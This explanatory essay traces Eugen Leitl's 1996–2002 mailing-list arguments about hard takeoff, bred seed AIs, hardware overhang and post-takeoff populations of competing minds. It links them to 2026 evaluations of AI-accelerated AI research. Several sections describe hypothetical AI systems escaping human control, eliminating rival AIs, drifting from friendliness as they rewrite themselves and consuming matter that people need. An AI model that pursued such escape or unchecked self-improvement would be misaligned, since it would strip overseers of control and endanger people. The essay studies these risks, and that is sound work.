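# Eugen Leitl on hard takeoff, self-improving AI and evolving populations of digital minds

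## Who is Eugen Leitl, and what was being argued on the Extropians and SL4 lists?

Eugen Leitl is a Munich-trained chemist and transhumanist who wrote about artificial intelligence on the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s and early 2000s. Transhumanists believe people should use technology to outgrow the limits of human biology, and the Extropians discussed how that might go. Leitl thought that an AI able to improve itself could escape control quickly, that its descendants would spread as a population of competing minds, and that ordinary humans would probably die as a side effect. He therefore wanted people to hold back the riskiest experiments until humans were harder to kill. He set out these views over about six years in e-mails, most of them replies to other people.

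Eugen Leitl took a bachelor's degree in chemistry and biochemistry at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich in 1996, according to a short biography published by the Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit concerned with preserving brains after death. His interests include privacy, virtual worlds, nanotechnology, computational neuroscience, cryonics (storing the dead at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them) and artificial life (the study of software populations that copy themselves, mutate and compete). He co-wrote a paper on additives that help tissue turn to glass instead of ice when it cools. He posted as "Eugene" from a University of Munich address until at least March 2002. By April, when he discussed simulations of a nematode worm in *Bulletin on the Status of Mind Uploading* (Leitl, 2002), he was using the name "Eugen" and had his own domain.

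Leitl's long post of September 1996, *The Joys Of Flesh*, is a good example of how he argued (Leitl, 1996). In it he answered John K Clark, another regular, on how much hardware a simulated brain would need. He assumed 10,000 synapses per neuron and about 60 bits per synapse, calculated 60 kilobits per neuron, and withdrew his earlier figure of one megabit as "garbage". His assumptions give 600 kilobits, so the earlier figure was closer. Clark thought a simulated brain might run a billion times faster than a living one. Leitl thought a hundred times was realistic and a thousand a stretch, because signals in any buildable machine would have to share wires and pass from neighbour to neighbour.

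In the same post he described his perspective as an engineer's. He distrusted the more ambitious kind of nanotechnology, in which machines place individual atoms, partly because it offended his "chemical intuition". He had more faith in molecular circuitry, which assembles itself from molecules such as proteins. This was still his main technical interest in October 2000, when Brian Atkins (2000) pointed out in *Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat* that a dangerous AI would want exactly this hardware too. Leitl (2000) agreed in the same thread. He said people would need the same hardware to run human minds, and that this was "about the only thing which can save our ass on the long run".

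### The two lists

Most of the dates for the Extropians come from Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*. Ben Goertzel was an AI developer, then building a system called Webmind, and he wrote as a critic who knew several of the people involved. The philosopher Max More and his friend T.O. Morrow produced the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988, in 50 copies. The network of readers around it led to the e-mail list in 1991, a conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. "Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy. What set the group apart, in Goertzel's account, was that it joined extreme technological optimism to libertarian politics, with most members wanting little government or none. (He knew only one Extropian well, so his history is worth more than his psychology of the membership.)

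Leitl was somewhat unusual in a group with those politics, because he came to want limits on research. He also disagreed with one of the group's heroes, the roboticist Hans Moravec. Goertzel quotes Moravec telling an interviewer in 1993 that people were "going to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket", and that this hardly mattered. Leitl expected something similar but minded a great deal, and in October 2000 he called that attitude a "form of mental derangement".

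SL4 came out of the same circle. The name stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale on which Eliezer Yudkowsky ranked ideas about the future by how much they shock people. Wilson (2004) used the scale on the list in *The Future of Human Evolution*, dismissing the legal consequences of AI as an "SL3-" topic, too tame to bother with. Yudkowsky was a young Extropian who mainly wanted to build a machine smarter than people and let it solve the other problems. Discussions on an earlier list of his led to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2000 to work on such a machine. Brian Atkins signed his posts as its director.

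The two lists overlapped from the start. Goertzel posted an excerpt from his forthcoming book to SL4 on 1 October 2000, Atkins forwarded it to the Extropians list the next day, and Leitl criticized it there line by line two days later. In April 2001, *Making HAL Your Pal* (Arctic Fox, 2001) directed Extropians readers to the SL4 archive for discussion of an open-source self-improving AI.

Several other people turn up repeatedly in Leitl's threads. Robin Hanson, an economist, was already questioning Leitl about advanced civilisations in 1996. (Hanson and Yudkowsky later held a long public debate, in 2008, about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly.) Hal Finney was a programmer known for his work on encryption. In June 1999 he and Leitl (1999), in *uploading*, discussed whether minds running on computers would have to economise on processors. Damien Broderick is an Australian science-fiction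 writer and critic. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, was one of Leitl's more exacting readers. Leitl, Yudkowsky, Sandberg and More all contributed to the *Transhumanist FAQ*, a shared statement of the movement's ideas from the 1990s, so Leitl was a regular in good standing.

### The vocabulary

The posts assume a good deal of jargon, and some of it shifts about.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay, *Technological Singularity*. He traced the idea to John von Neumann, who had spoken in the 1950s of accelerating progress approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. In Vinge's own version, people can no longer follow or predict what happens once greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive technical change. He also cited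 the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. The usual name for this loop is recursive self-improvement, but Leitl called it positive autofeedback.

Goertzel used "Singularity" more narrowly, for the moment when AI first exceeds human intelligence. In an exchange with Leitl in late 1998, Yudkowsky also used it for whatever comes out of the event, so there could be many Singularities in the universe, each expanding at the speed of light. Readers usually need a sentence or two of context to tell which meaning is intended.

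A seed AI is an initial program of modest intelligence that makes itself smarter by rewriting its own code. Leitl called one "critical" or "supercritical" when this process sustains itself, by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction. The result is a takeoff, which GreaterWrong's *AI Takeoff* defines as the passage from some threshold, often human level, to an intelligence able to control the fate of civilisation. A soft takeoff lasts years or decades, while a hard takeoff lasts perhaps months or days. In *fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, Leitl (2002) described the sort of thing he feared as "hard-edged positive feedback autoenhancement loops".

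An upload is a human mind copied from a brain and run on a computer. In *Mind Uploading*, which appeared in a book Broderick co-edited, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) describes two routes: replacing the brain part by part, or scanning it and loading the result into a machine. The second route explains why so many people on the list cared about cryonics. A September 1999 post in the thread *Singularity?* describes freezing, slicing and scanning as the cheapest method, and recommends working on the freezing first.

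"Singleton" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a single agent or authority that no rival can challenge. The SL4 regulars also spoke of a "Sysop", an AI that would run the world roughly as a system operator runs a shared computer. In a post of 25 September, Leitl (2000) used a ruder term, "pet god", for what he took Yudkowsky to be building.

Yudkowsky called his project Friendly AI, with a capital F. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the design features that he thought would make a self-improving AI benevolent. It appeared about nine months after he and Leitl first had a big argument about friendliness, so "friendly" in the posts from 2000 sometimes refers to Yudkowsky's project and sometimes has its ordinary meaning.

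Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), "AFUTD" on the lists, is set in a galaxy where location limits how intelligent anything can be. The Powers, superintelligences that mostly ignore lesser species, live in the outermost region. The Blight is a hostile Power that human researchers accidentally wake in an ancient archive. It takes over people, whole civilisations and other Powers. Something called Countermeasure exists to stop it.

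List members used the book as a source of worked examples. In the 1998 exchange, Leitl and Yudkowsky spend several paragraphs on skrodes, the wheeled carts that carry the novel's plant-like aliens and have a hidden function. They were partly fans arguing over a plot hole, but they were also debating a serious question, whether a superintelligence can hide a trap in a design that another superintelligence inspects. Leitl later used "Blight" for any runaway AI that destroys the life around it. In June 2002 he told Yudkowsky that any seed to go critical was "defaulted for Blight". Yudkowsky (2002) objected at once to the word "defaulted" in the same *hungry beaver* thread.

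"SI" means superintelligence, ">H" means transhuman, "mehum" means a mere human, and computronium is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows.

### The threads

Leitl's posts on these subjects fall into five clusters.

- August and September 1996, on expansion into space. Leitl (1996), in *The Great Filter*, was discussing with Hanson why the sky is silent, and whether the silence means that advanced civilisations stay at home and compute. The question in Leitl (1996), *Darwinian Extropy*, was closely related: would an advanced agent ever bother to send out probes, when it could use the same matter for computing?
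- Late 1998, on competition after a Singularity. The archived copy has lost its subject line. Leitl and Yudkowsky disagreed over whether evolution continues among minds far beyond the human level.
- September and October 2000, on whether AI would be friendly. Leitl (2000), in *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, was writing in this thread by 6 September, and Leitl's post of 2 October 2000 shows it still going nearly four weeks later. The exchange with Brian Atkins about what the Singularity Institute should do ran alongside it. Then came *Let's hear Eugene's ideas* (2000), in which Broderick was the other party and the subject was how Leitl himself would go about producing an AI.
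- April and May 2001, on keeping AI at bay. This began on 30 April with Leitl (2001), in *How to help create a singularity*, on whether existing programming languages and hardware were good enough. By 2 May the subject line had become *Keeping AI at bay* (2001), and Leitl was debating with Sandberg how far evolutionary methods and more computing power could carry an AI. Two days later Leitl, in another post to that thread, said that he personally wanted only "incremental patches to the human condition".
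- March to June 2002, on Friendly AI. Leitl (2002), in *Revolting AI*, took up whether Yudkowsky's project was plausible or desirable. The *hungry beaver* thread in early June concerned what an AI would do with the part of the Earth it took over, and who would answer for it. In Leitl (2002), *Fluffy bunnies and the FAI*, the issue was whether anyone could in practice slow AI research down for long enough to develop uploading first.

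### How far the posts can be trusted

These are list posts that nobody reviewed or edited. Leitl wrote fast, which can lead to numerical errors like his slip over bits per neuron. In that post he called his own maths "notoriously weak". He also expressed doubts about some of his own arguments. In May 2001, after several paragraphs on how biological evolution might have learned to evolve better, he told Sandberg that this had been "pure speculation". He had opened the same message by asking how he was supposed to "weasel" out of half-baked arguments with such an attentive opponent. His nomination of Goertzel for an "Evil People" list was a rude joke about a book excerpt and shouldn't be read as a considered judgement.

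It can also be hard to tell who wrote what. Everyone on the lists replied by quoting the other person and writing between the quoted lines, so a single message can hold three people's words, and some of Leitl's survive only in other people's replies. Opponents' summaries can also be mistaken for Leitl's own statements. In the 1998 exchange, Yudkowsky lists three assumptions under Leitl's name, among them that intelligent design is inherently fragile. The list is useful and may well be fair, but the wording is Yudkowsky's.

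Nearly all of this material comes from the Extropians archive. A search of the SL4 archive found one post by Leitl, *NYT Machines Are Filling In for Troops* (17 April 2002), in which he forwarded a newspaper article about military robots and added a single sentence saying that fighting has aspects of true intelligence. He certainly wrote more there, because Samantha Atkins's reply *Seed AI milestones*, posted to SL4 in February 2002, quotes several paragraphs of his on why programmers writing an AI by hand would fall short. His original message has not turned up.

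## Why did he expect self-improving AI to take off fast, and what did hardware have to do with it?

Leitl expected a fast takeoff because he thought the world was accumulating computing power that nobody knew how to use. He explained this most fully on 1 May 2001, in the *Keeping AI at bay* thread, after Damien Broderick asked him how people would know when they were ready for AI.

Leitl wrote that hardware improves much faster than people get better at writing software, so the gap between what machines could do and what people make them do keeps growing. He expected chips with rewirable circuits, molecular electronics and fast optical networks to widen it further, all of them running "buggy, bloated pieces of man-made code". In his scenario, somebody then finds an evolutionary method that uses this hardware far better, breeds the core of an AI with it, and lets the result into the network,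 on purpose or by accident. He wrote that "very soon, we're no longer in control."

He expected a fast takeoff because so much computing capacity sat idle, which later writers call a hardware overhang. An AI could spread onto machines that were already built and networked, whereas one that had to wait for new factories could grow only as fast as they were built. On this argument, the longer programmers go on writing poor software, the bigger the jump will be when it comes, though Hal Finney had listed slow progress in software as a reason not to worry.

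Leitl also thought a bred AI would waste very little. It would have evolved on the hardware and would "hug" it closely, while human software sits on layers of older human software. (An upload would be far slower on the same machine, because it would have to imitate neurons in detail.)

### Two bottlenecks and two stages

Idle hardware explains a single jump, but to explain why an AI would keep improving afterwards, Leitl relied on the account he had given Broderick on 6 October 2000, in *Let's hear Eugene's ideas*. He named two bottlenecks there. One was hardware with enough speed and storage, and the other was a way to "program" it to act intelligently. He thought the two were connected, since a machine's layout limits which kinds of program run well on it.

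Leitl's plan had two stages. First, people would use the hardware they already had to search for a general method of making digital systems intelligent, taking hints from neuroscience and artificial life. Then the systems would improve themselves, looking for the best possible combination of hardware and software. Leitl thought the AIs could handle the second stage on their own. He also expected the "positive autofeedback loops" to occur in that stage, and he wanted anyone who tried it to be very, very careful.

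Human effort sets the pace of improvement at first, then stops being a factor. Most of the disagreement over hard takeoff is about how suddenly that happens.

### Why the program had to be bred

In September 2000, Leitl explained to Samantha Atkins why he didn't expect programmers to write an AI by hand. He said most scientific software is a fairly small engine that works through a mountain of data again and again, and the code might be a few per cent of the whole. A person can write the engine in a text editor, but "the mountain of data is where most of the magic is", and nobody can type that in. He thought the only realistic ways to get the data were to grow it with an evolutionary algorithm or to scan an animal's brain.

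This was his objection to Cyc, a long-running project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand as explicit statements. He couldn't see it working, because "even groups of people are just not smart enough for that". A week later Leitl extended the point to software in general. He said programmers had proven methods for writing code with few defects, but that these failed on very complex systems. He saw no way to produce systems that were both complex and robust except evolutionary algorithms.

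Leitl gave what he called a preliminary recipe for evolving artificial creatures. Each creature's only contact with the world is through one set of sensory inputs and one set of outputs that control movement. Between them is a growing network of automata, simple units that hold some state and can alter the state of the units they connect to. The creature's genome specifies how the units behave, how they make and break connections, and how the network is wired at birth. Leitl included the initial wiring because newborn animals are "anything but randomly wired" and inherit the results of earlier generations' evolution. The genome also contains the rules for mutation, so that which parts change, and how often, can itself improve through evolution.

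Testing is the most demanding part of an evolutionary algorithm, because every candidate has to be scored. Leitl told Samantha Atkins that the tests would take longer as the creatures got smarter. Seeing whether one can pick up a ball takes under a second of its own time, but a test of more advanced abilities could take hours. He thought that just working out how to mutate the creatures efficiently would need a cubic foot of computronium, or every computer on the Net in 15 to 20 years. For the moment he would have tested them in physical robots, since no computer could simulate a complex world in real time. These demands count somewhat against a fast takeoff, at least by breeding, but he never said how much.

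### The hardware figures

In the October post, Leitl wanted to run his creatures on a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell repeatedly updates its state according to the states of its neighbours. The advantage is that a cellular automaton is easy to divide among many processors. Each processor handles a block of cells and only has to send neighbouring processors the states of the cells on the block's surface. Adding processors therefore allows a larger grid without making it much slower.

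He illustrated this with a machine he thought the researcher Hugo de Garis should have bought. De Garis was trying to evolve circuits to control a small robot, using custom hardware that Leitl considered puny. Leitl would have wired together 1,000 digital signal processors, which are cheap chips made for handling sound and images. Together they would hold about a gigabyte, fit in a large tower case and use 2 to 5 kilowatts. At one byte per cell, a gigabyte holds a billion cells, so each processor would handle a cube of 100 × 100 × 100. Only about 60,000 of the million cells in each cube are on its surface, so roughly 6 per cent of the data has to move between processors at each step.

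He guessed that this machine would update every cell about 100 times a second, or 100 billion cell updates a second. In the same post he estimated the basic time step of a nervous system at about a thousandth of a second. If one update corresponds to one such step, the creatures would run at a tenth of natural speed, and a test lasting an hour for them would take ten hours.

A cheap phone now has more than a gigabyte of memory. A gigabyte was also tiny by Leitl's own standards, since his 1996 assumptions come to 600 kilobits per neuron, which leaves room for about 13,000 neurons. He would have answered that a bred mind needn't store its synapses so wastefully. But he meant the machine as a research tool, and he told the list that Yudkowsky was "below my radar screen" until Yudkowsky had hardware of this class or far beyond it and meant to breed a superintelligence.

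The next step up was a silicon wafer covered entirely with cells. Leitl estimated 10,000 cells per square millimetre and "almost a billion" on a wafer 300 mm across. Such a wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so it would hold about 700 million. He gave the size of a cell as "~10 um^2", but ten square micrometres would allow ten times as many cells. He probably meant a square ten micrometres on a side, which matches his density and also his claim that shrinking the cells to about one micrometre, with molecular circuitry, would gain a factor of a hundred.

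Stacking cells of that size in three dimensions gives a billion in a cubic millimetre and a trillion (10^12) in a sugar cube. He thought the wafer's cells might change state up to 100 billion times a second if anything could carry away the heat. That condition would be hard to meet, and he offered no solution.

| Machine | Cells | Updates per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 signal processors | about 1 billion | about 100 |
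| One 300 mm silicon wafer | about 700 million | up to 100 billion, heat permitting |
| Sugar cube of molecular circuitry | about 1 trillion | not given |

Leitl changed his mind several times about how much of the necessary hardware already existed. In September 2000 he expected the whole Net to be large enough for breeding in 15 to 20 years. On 3 October he argued that below a certain threshold of memory and speed even perfect software could not get beyond human scale, but added that "the Net as a whole is certainly adequate". By late May 2001 the Net no longer looked dangerous to him. In *AIs on the Internut*, Leitl (2001) explained that the individual computers had too few transistors, the links between them were slow, and the network branched like a tree, whereas a dense local mesh with a few long-distance connections would suit a mind better. He thought things might be different in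 several decades, and conceded that, despite his assertive tone, he couldn't know.

These claims can be partly reconciled. The October remark was about securing networks against worms (programs that spread by themselves), and a network might be big enough to run a finished AI but too small to breed one. Leitl didn't draw that distinction, but his unused-hardware argument depends on it. If the Net could not have supported a runaway AI in 2001, the argument relied on a forecast that enough idle hardware would exist later.

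### Growth from scattered nuclei

By June 2002 Yudkowsky was pressing Leitl to say how anyone could slow a takeoff down. Leitl replied that the process looks like "nucleated exponential processes in an otherwise slowly changing substrate". Crystals form this way in a cooling liquid. A few specks appear, and each one grows while the liquid around it changes little. Here the specks are seed AIs, and people can influence both how many there are and the strength of the feedback that makes each one grow.

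He wrote no equation, but a simple one shows how different these two levers are. The following is an illustration and not Leitl's own calculation. Suppose there are N nuclei, each starting with capability x0 and growing at a constant rate k. Their combined capability reaches a dangerous level X after a time

t = (1/k) ln(X / (N x0)).

If capability doubles every month and has to grow 1,024-fold, it needs ten doublings, which take ten months. Shutting down half the projects extends this to eleven months, because halving N delays the process by exactly one doubling time. Halving the growth rate instead extends it to twenty. To gain those ten extra months by closing projects alone, the authorities would have to close all but one in every 1,024.

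If anything, the formula overstates the effect of the first lever. It adds all the nuclei together, but a single runaway AI could be enough, in which case closing the others makes no difference unless it delays the fastest one. The formula also keeps k constant, although k would rise if an AI got better at improving itself and fall if it ran out of easy improvements.

Leitl wanted to use both levers on the early stages only, to give "slow systems" such as people time to adapt. (The restrictions on research that he had in mind are a separate matter.)

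### What people said against it

In October 2000, Finney objected that self-improvement could not really take off until people had built a superhuman intelligence by themselves. He said a person with an IQ of 100 is evidently not smart enough to work out how to make an AI, or somebody would have done it years ago. He therefore expected progress to human level to be slow and frustrating, with capability increasing a little at a time and the public getting plenty of warning.

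Leitl replied that a mindless process can produce minds. Co-evolution is "dirt stupid", he wrote, yet it produced people. This is a good answer to the claim that a designer has to be at least as clever as the design, but it doesn't show that the process would be fast. Evolution took billions of years and a whole planet to produce people, and Leitl's own remarks about the resources needed for testing suggest that a shortcut would also require a lot of them. Finney could have accepted the reply and still expected gradual progress.

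A different objection had come up on the list two years earlier, in the 1998 thread *Human AI to superhuman*. It was that other processes of growth rarely find a long run of easy, large improvements, so there was little reason to expect an isolated seed AI to find one in its own design. The reply was that even smooth curves turn sharp once positive feedback is added. That can happen, but it depends on whether each improvement makes further ones easier faster than the easy ones run out, which nobody in 1998 could measure.

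Leitl had urged the Singularity Institute to reconsider its project, especially if it meant to use evolutionary algorithms. Its director, Brian Atkins, replied that it had no plans to use them, so the Institute was "the least of your worries", and pointed him towards de Garis and Goertzel. Leitl's case for a sudden jump did depend on evolutionary methods, but his later objections to Yudkowsky covered any runaway seed AI, however it was made.

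Despite their quarrel, Leitl and Yudkowsky both assumed that AI would soon make significant progress. In June 2002 Finney said he saw little evidence that it was on a successful path at all. He argued that Cyc was failing badly, that mainstream researchers had not endorsed Yudkowsky's plan, and that nanotechnology, biotechnology and brain enhancement would probably cause severe trouble long before AI did. He asked Leitl for a time frame. In October 2000 Leitl had told Atkins that the threat would not become relevant for two to three decades, which meant roughly 2020 to 2030. Finney was right about the state of the field in 2002, but Leitl's dates have held up better than Finney's prediction that other technologies would cause trouble first.

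Leitl was also less sure of a hard takeoff than his tone suggests. When Yudkowsky told him that a hard-edged Singularity would occur naturally and that he had already agreed it would, Leitl denied both claims. He accepted only that one was "feasible in principle" and declined to say how probable it was. But he took it for granted that the result would be disastrous if a seed did go critical.

He also distinguished growth in software from growth in the physical world. In May 2002 Robert Bradbury, another list member, questioned whether a hard takeoff made sense physically. Leitl agreed that there are "clearly kinetic limits to the rate of growth". Some technologies might need the whole energy output of a star, and reaching each such threshold would take time. But he thought that, starting with asteroids and other loose material, it would "not take many years to dim the Sun".

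### What has happened since

The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that their makers trained by gradient descent rather than by evolution. An evolutionary algorithm changes a candidate at random and measures only whether its score went up or down. Gradient descent calculates which way to change each of the network's adjustable numbers to reduce the error, then adjusts them all together. It is a far more efficient search, and was already a standard way to train neural networks when Leitl was writing.

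He was still right about what such a system would look like. A large neural network consists of a fairly small program and a huge set of numbers that nobody typed in, very much as he told Samantha Atkins. But he was wrong to think that the numbers could come only from evolution or a scanned brain. They came from training on huge amounts of text and other material that people had made.

His feedback loop has also begun to appear, and the best evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a METR team spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data on performance, computing power and staffing and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and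 October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from increasing.

The estimate has some weaknesses. Lorica notes that it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Most of what persuaded the evaluators is also secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the most informative evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. In METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's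 Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling is a bigger change than it may sound beside what Leitl had in mind. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. The growth rates of these two factors add, so if computing power keeps growing at its old pace, the methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall growth rate. She suggests 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

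Better methods need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and allowing for this she estimates about 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times.

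Cotra thinks the gain could compound very quickly, and her naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Her model includes the worry from 1998 that improvements get harder to find. The feedback can more than offset that difficulty, but whether it will is still an open question. In the formula for scattered nuclei, METR's estimate roughly corresponds to doubling k, which halves the remaining wait.

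Idle hardware is the part of Leitl's argument that fits today's conditions worst. In Cotra's account, computing power is scarce, and researchers need more of it to test their ideas. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). It would have little reason to do so if there were plenty of unused capacity. Some slack remains, because better methods keep getting more out of the same chips. But companies have been using that slack gradually, with people involved throughout, while Leitl's scenario needed somebody to release a great deal of it at once.

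Google DeepMind has described its own progress in two rather different ways. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had automated some parts of the work. On 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He was probably using the term loosely, for AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. He also credited it with faster releases, but these don't necessarily mean that capability is growing faster. The News International reports that AI was heavily involved in 91 per cent of the laboratory's code changes by September, up from 44 per cent in April, but that about 88 per cent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. As Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind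 Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop runs on its own. It would have to do so to count as critical in Leitl's terms.

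## Did he expect one winning AI or a population of competing minds?

Leitl expected a single AI to enter the self-improvement loop first and eliminate its rivals, and its descendants to then branch into a population of competing minds. He didn't spell out this order until September 2000, but he was already defending the idea of a population in late 1998, when Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he couldn't believe in a Singularity of separate individuals.

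### The 1998 exchange

Yudkowsky thought that goals converge at high enough levels of intelligence, "just like pictures of the truth". Leitl asked whether he meant that evolution would stop. Yudkowsky concluded that they were starting from incompatible assumptions, and listed three for each.

| | Leitl, as Yudkowsky summarised him | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Many entities have conflicting goals, and some try to destroy or consume others | Values are objective, so goals converge and nobody competes |
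| Evolution | Nearly always the best way to make something robust and efficient | The best method that needs no intelligence, but a superintelligence can easily outdo it |
| Fragility | Any intelligent design is fragile, because one failed part can destroy the whole | Human designs are fragile, because people are slow and can attend to only one thing at a time |

Leitl had written that new variety would come from both rational design and Darwinian evolution, so the summary makes him sound more hostile to design than he was. He imagined a "virtual ecology" running on the best hardware that physics allows. Its inhabitants would range from replicators simpler than a virus up to "godlike intelligences". As the population grew, it would convert more and more matter into hardware.

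Leitl thought the alternative, a civilisation of identical minds, would be unstable. Some part of one copy would mutate and begin to multiply at the expense of the rest. Every other copy would have the same weaknesses, so the mutant would spread through them "like a brush fire". He objected to shared components for the same reason. Yudkowsky had said that the Y2K bug, the widely feared failure of computer dates on 1 January 2000, would be no problem if every date in the world ran through a single module. Leitl answered that a bug in that module would wipe out everyone who relied on it, and that the descendants of any system with its own working module would take their place.

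Yudkowsky accepted that errors in a big enough computer would eventually produce a "voracious subprocess", and that the system would need defences against it. But he thought these defences would be cheap, because the complexity of mutant attackers grows only as the logarithm of computing power. He didn't show his working. The reasoning may have been that if an attack is L bits long and errors have to hit on it by pure chance, finding it takes about 2^L tries. With C tries, the longest attack likely to turn up has a length of about

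L = log2(C).

For 10^30 tries this is about 100 bits, and a thousand times more computing power adds only another ten. A superintelligence should be able to deal with an attacker that simple.

This calculation assumes that the whole attack has to appear at once. Evolution keeps partial successes and builds on them, and if each correct bit helped the mutant spread a little, a few hundred tries could be enough to find all 100. A cancer cell needs relatively few mutations because it starts with a working cell's machinery, and a rogue part of a superintelligence would start with much better machinery. Leitl's argument assumes that copying errors are common enough to matter and that the other copies can't spot a mutant and repair it in time.

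Yudkowsky also made an exception for deliberate attack, which he didn't expect because he thought goals would converge. By June 2002 he counted a hostile self-improving AI as one way humanity could go extinct, which made the exception harder for him to dismiss.

Bostrom (2004) later dealt with the same problem in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He thought advanced beings could make copying errors negligible, for instance by encrypting a replicator so that almost any random change would destroy it. But minds also change when they learn, grow or swap parts with each other, and he doubted that anyone could predict all the results. Preventing every dangerous variant might require a completely static society. Yudkowsky was therefore probably right about random mutation, but perfect copies of a mind could still diverge as they learn.

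Leitl also wasn't certain that variety would last. In July 1998 he suggested that "gray goo", a swarm of the smallest possible self-copying machines, might be so well adapted that "nothing significantly more complex could evolve". Alternatively, individuals might grow to the size of stars or larger. He thought artificial-life experiments on the question would be fun.

### One winner, then many descendants

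In September 2000 another list member, J. R. Molloy, suggested keeping AI friendly through selective breeding. The early AIs would differ from one another, so people could pick the friendliest as parents of the next generation, and the friendly ones would help by "terminating unfriendlies".

Leitl replied on 27 September that "only the one AI which falls into the autofeedback loop counts". Its self-enhancement would eliminate all the other contestants, so it would pass alone through what he called the diversity bottleneck. "Only then it radiates," he added. In biology, a bottleneck is an event that leaves so few survivors that all later members of the population inherit their traits, and a radiation is the rapid branching of one lineage into many forms that live in different ways, as happened with mammals after the dinosaurs died out.

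This sequence explains how Leitl could describe a single winner in one post and an ecology in the next. It also explains why he thought Molloy's plan would fail. Molloy wanted to improve a whole population of AIs, but only one of them would have any influence on the future. Even if 99 out of 100 were friendly, the unfriendly one could enter the loop first.

Taken alone, that is a weak objection, because a breeder who makes 99 per cent of the candidates friendly has greatly improved the odds. Leitl's more serious objection was that even a friendly AI would rewrite itself many times, and he asked Molloy to explain why it should remain friendly as it did so. He gave no argument that it wouldn't, only that too much was at stake to count on it. He also remarked that "terminating" sounded rather unfriendly and would invite retaliation among co-evolving AIs.

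Some readers took away only the first half of the sequence. On 2 October James Rogers quoted a message in which Yudkowsky said he was becoming confused by Leitl's posts. Yudkowsky recalled Leitl replying to Molloy that "one-mind-wins all even in a multi-AI scenario". His summary is accurate up to the bottleneck but leaves out the radiation that follows. On the same day Leitl reminded a member who signed as CYMM that evolution needs a population and can't happen to a single individual.

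Rogers doubted that the first AI had to escape. It would be subject to the same physics as everyone else, so its makers could limit its resources until they had contingency plans. If they succeeded, or if several AIs improved at about the same rate, there would be no bottleneck and the competition would begin with many founders instead of one. A hard takeoff is therefore necessary for Leitl's single winner but not for his ecology.

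The sequence also assumes that an AI strong enough to eliminate every rival would let its own descendants become rivals. Leitl didn't explain why in 2000, but his 1998 posts contain two reasons. One is that a monoculture is unstable. The other is distance. A mind whose clock ticks every nanosecond would wait 60 billion ticks for a signal from one light-minute away, so its remote parts would have to make their own decisions. Leitl concluded that individuals would stay fairly compact. But copies that can't consult each other may still want the same things, so distance produces competition only if their goals also diverge.

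### Niches, space and the food web

CYMM had proposed a more comfortable outcome. If the machines evolved billions of times faster than people, they might soon stop competing for the same resources. They might even discover a new physical environment and move there, and people might not notice.

Leitl answered that it depended on whether the AI left for the new environment before or after radiating into varied descendants. An AI that left first would vanish, while one that radiated first would fill the old niches as well as the new ones. He bet on the second outcome, provided there was any new physics to discover. The original AI might go off to the "Great Beyond", but those it left behind would be "still ruining the real estate prices in the neighbourhood". "Radiating species attempt to fill all available niches," he wrote, even when some niches are much more comfortable than others, because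 the descendants spread out at random over the possible designs.

This is a good argument if nobody controls the descendants. It needs only a few of them to stay, and those few would then multiply. It fails if the first AI can decide what its descendants will want, which is again what he and Yudkowsky had disagreed about in 1998. (What happens to people whose niche is already occupied is the subject of the next section.)

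Leitl had come to a similar view of outer space in stages. In his 1996 discussion with Hanson about probes, he thought a self-copying probe was so small that nobody would miss its mass. He reasoned that matter and energy would be scarce unless computation could do without them, so expansion seemed logical. Yet astronomers see no sign of it. He concluded that either a series of obstacles stops civilisations from getting that far, or they "transcend" and pass out of sight, and he said he much preferred the second explanation.

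By October 2000 he had an argument against it. He told CYMM that not every culture would necessarily transcend, and a culture that didn't would "get amplified all over the place" and become visible. This applies the niche argument to whole civilisations instead of individual AIs. He now thought the conditions for intelligent life were very rare.

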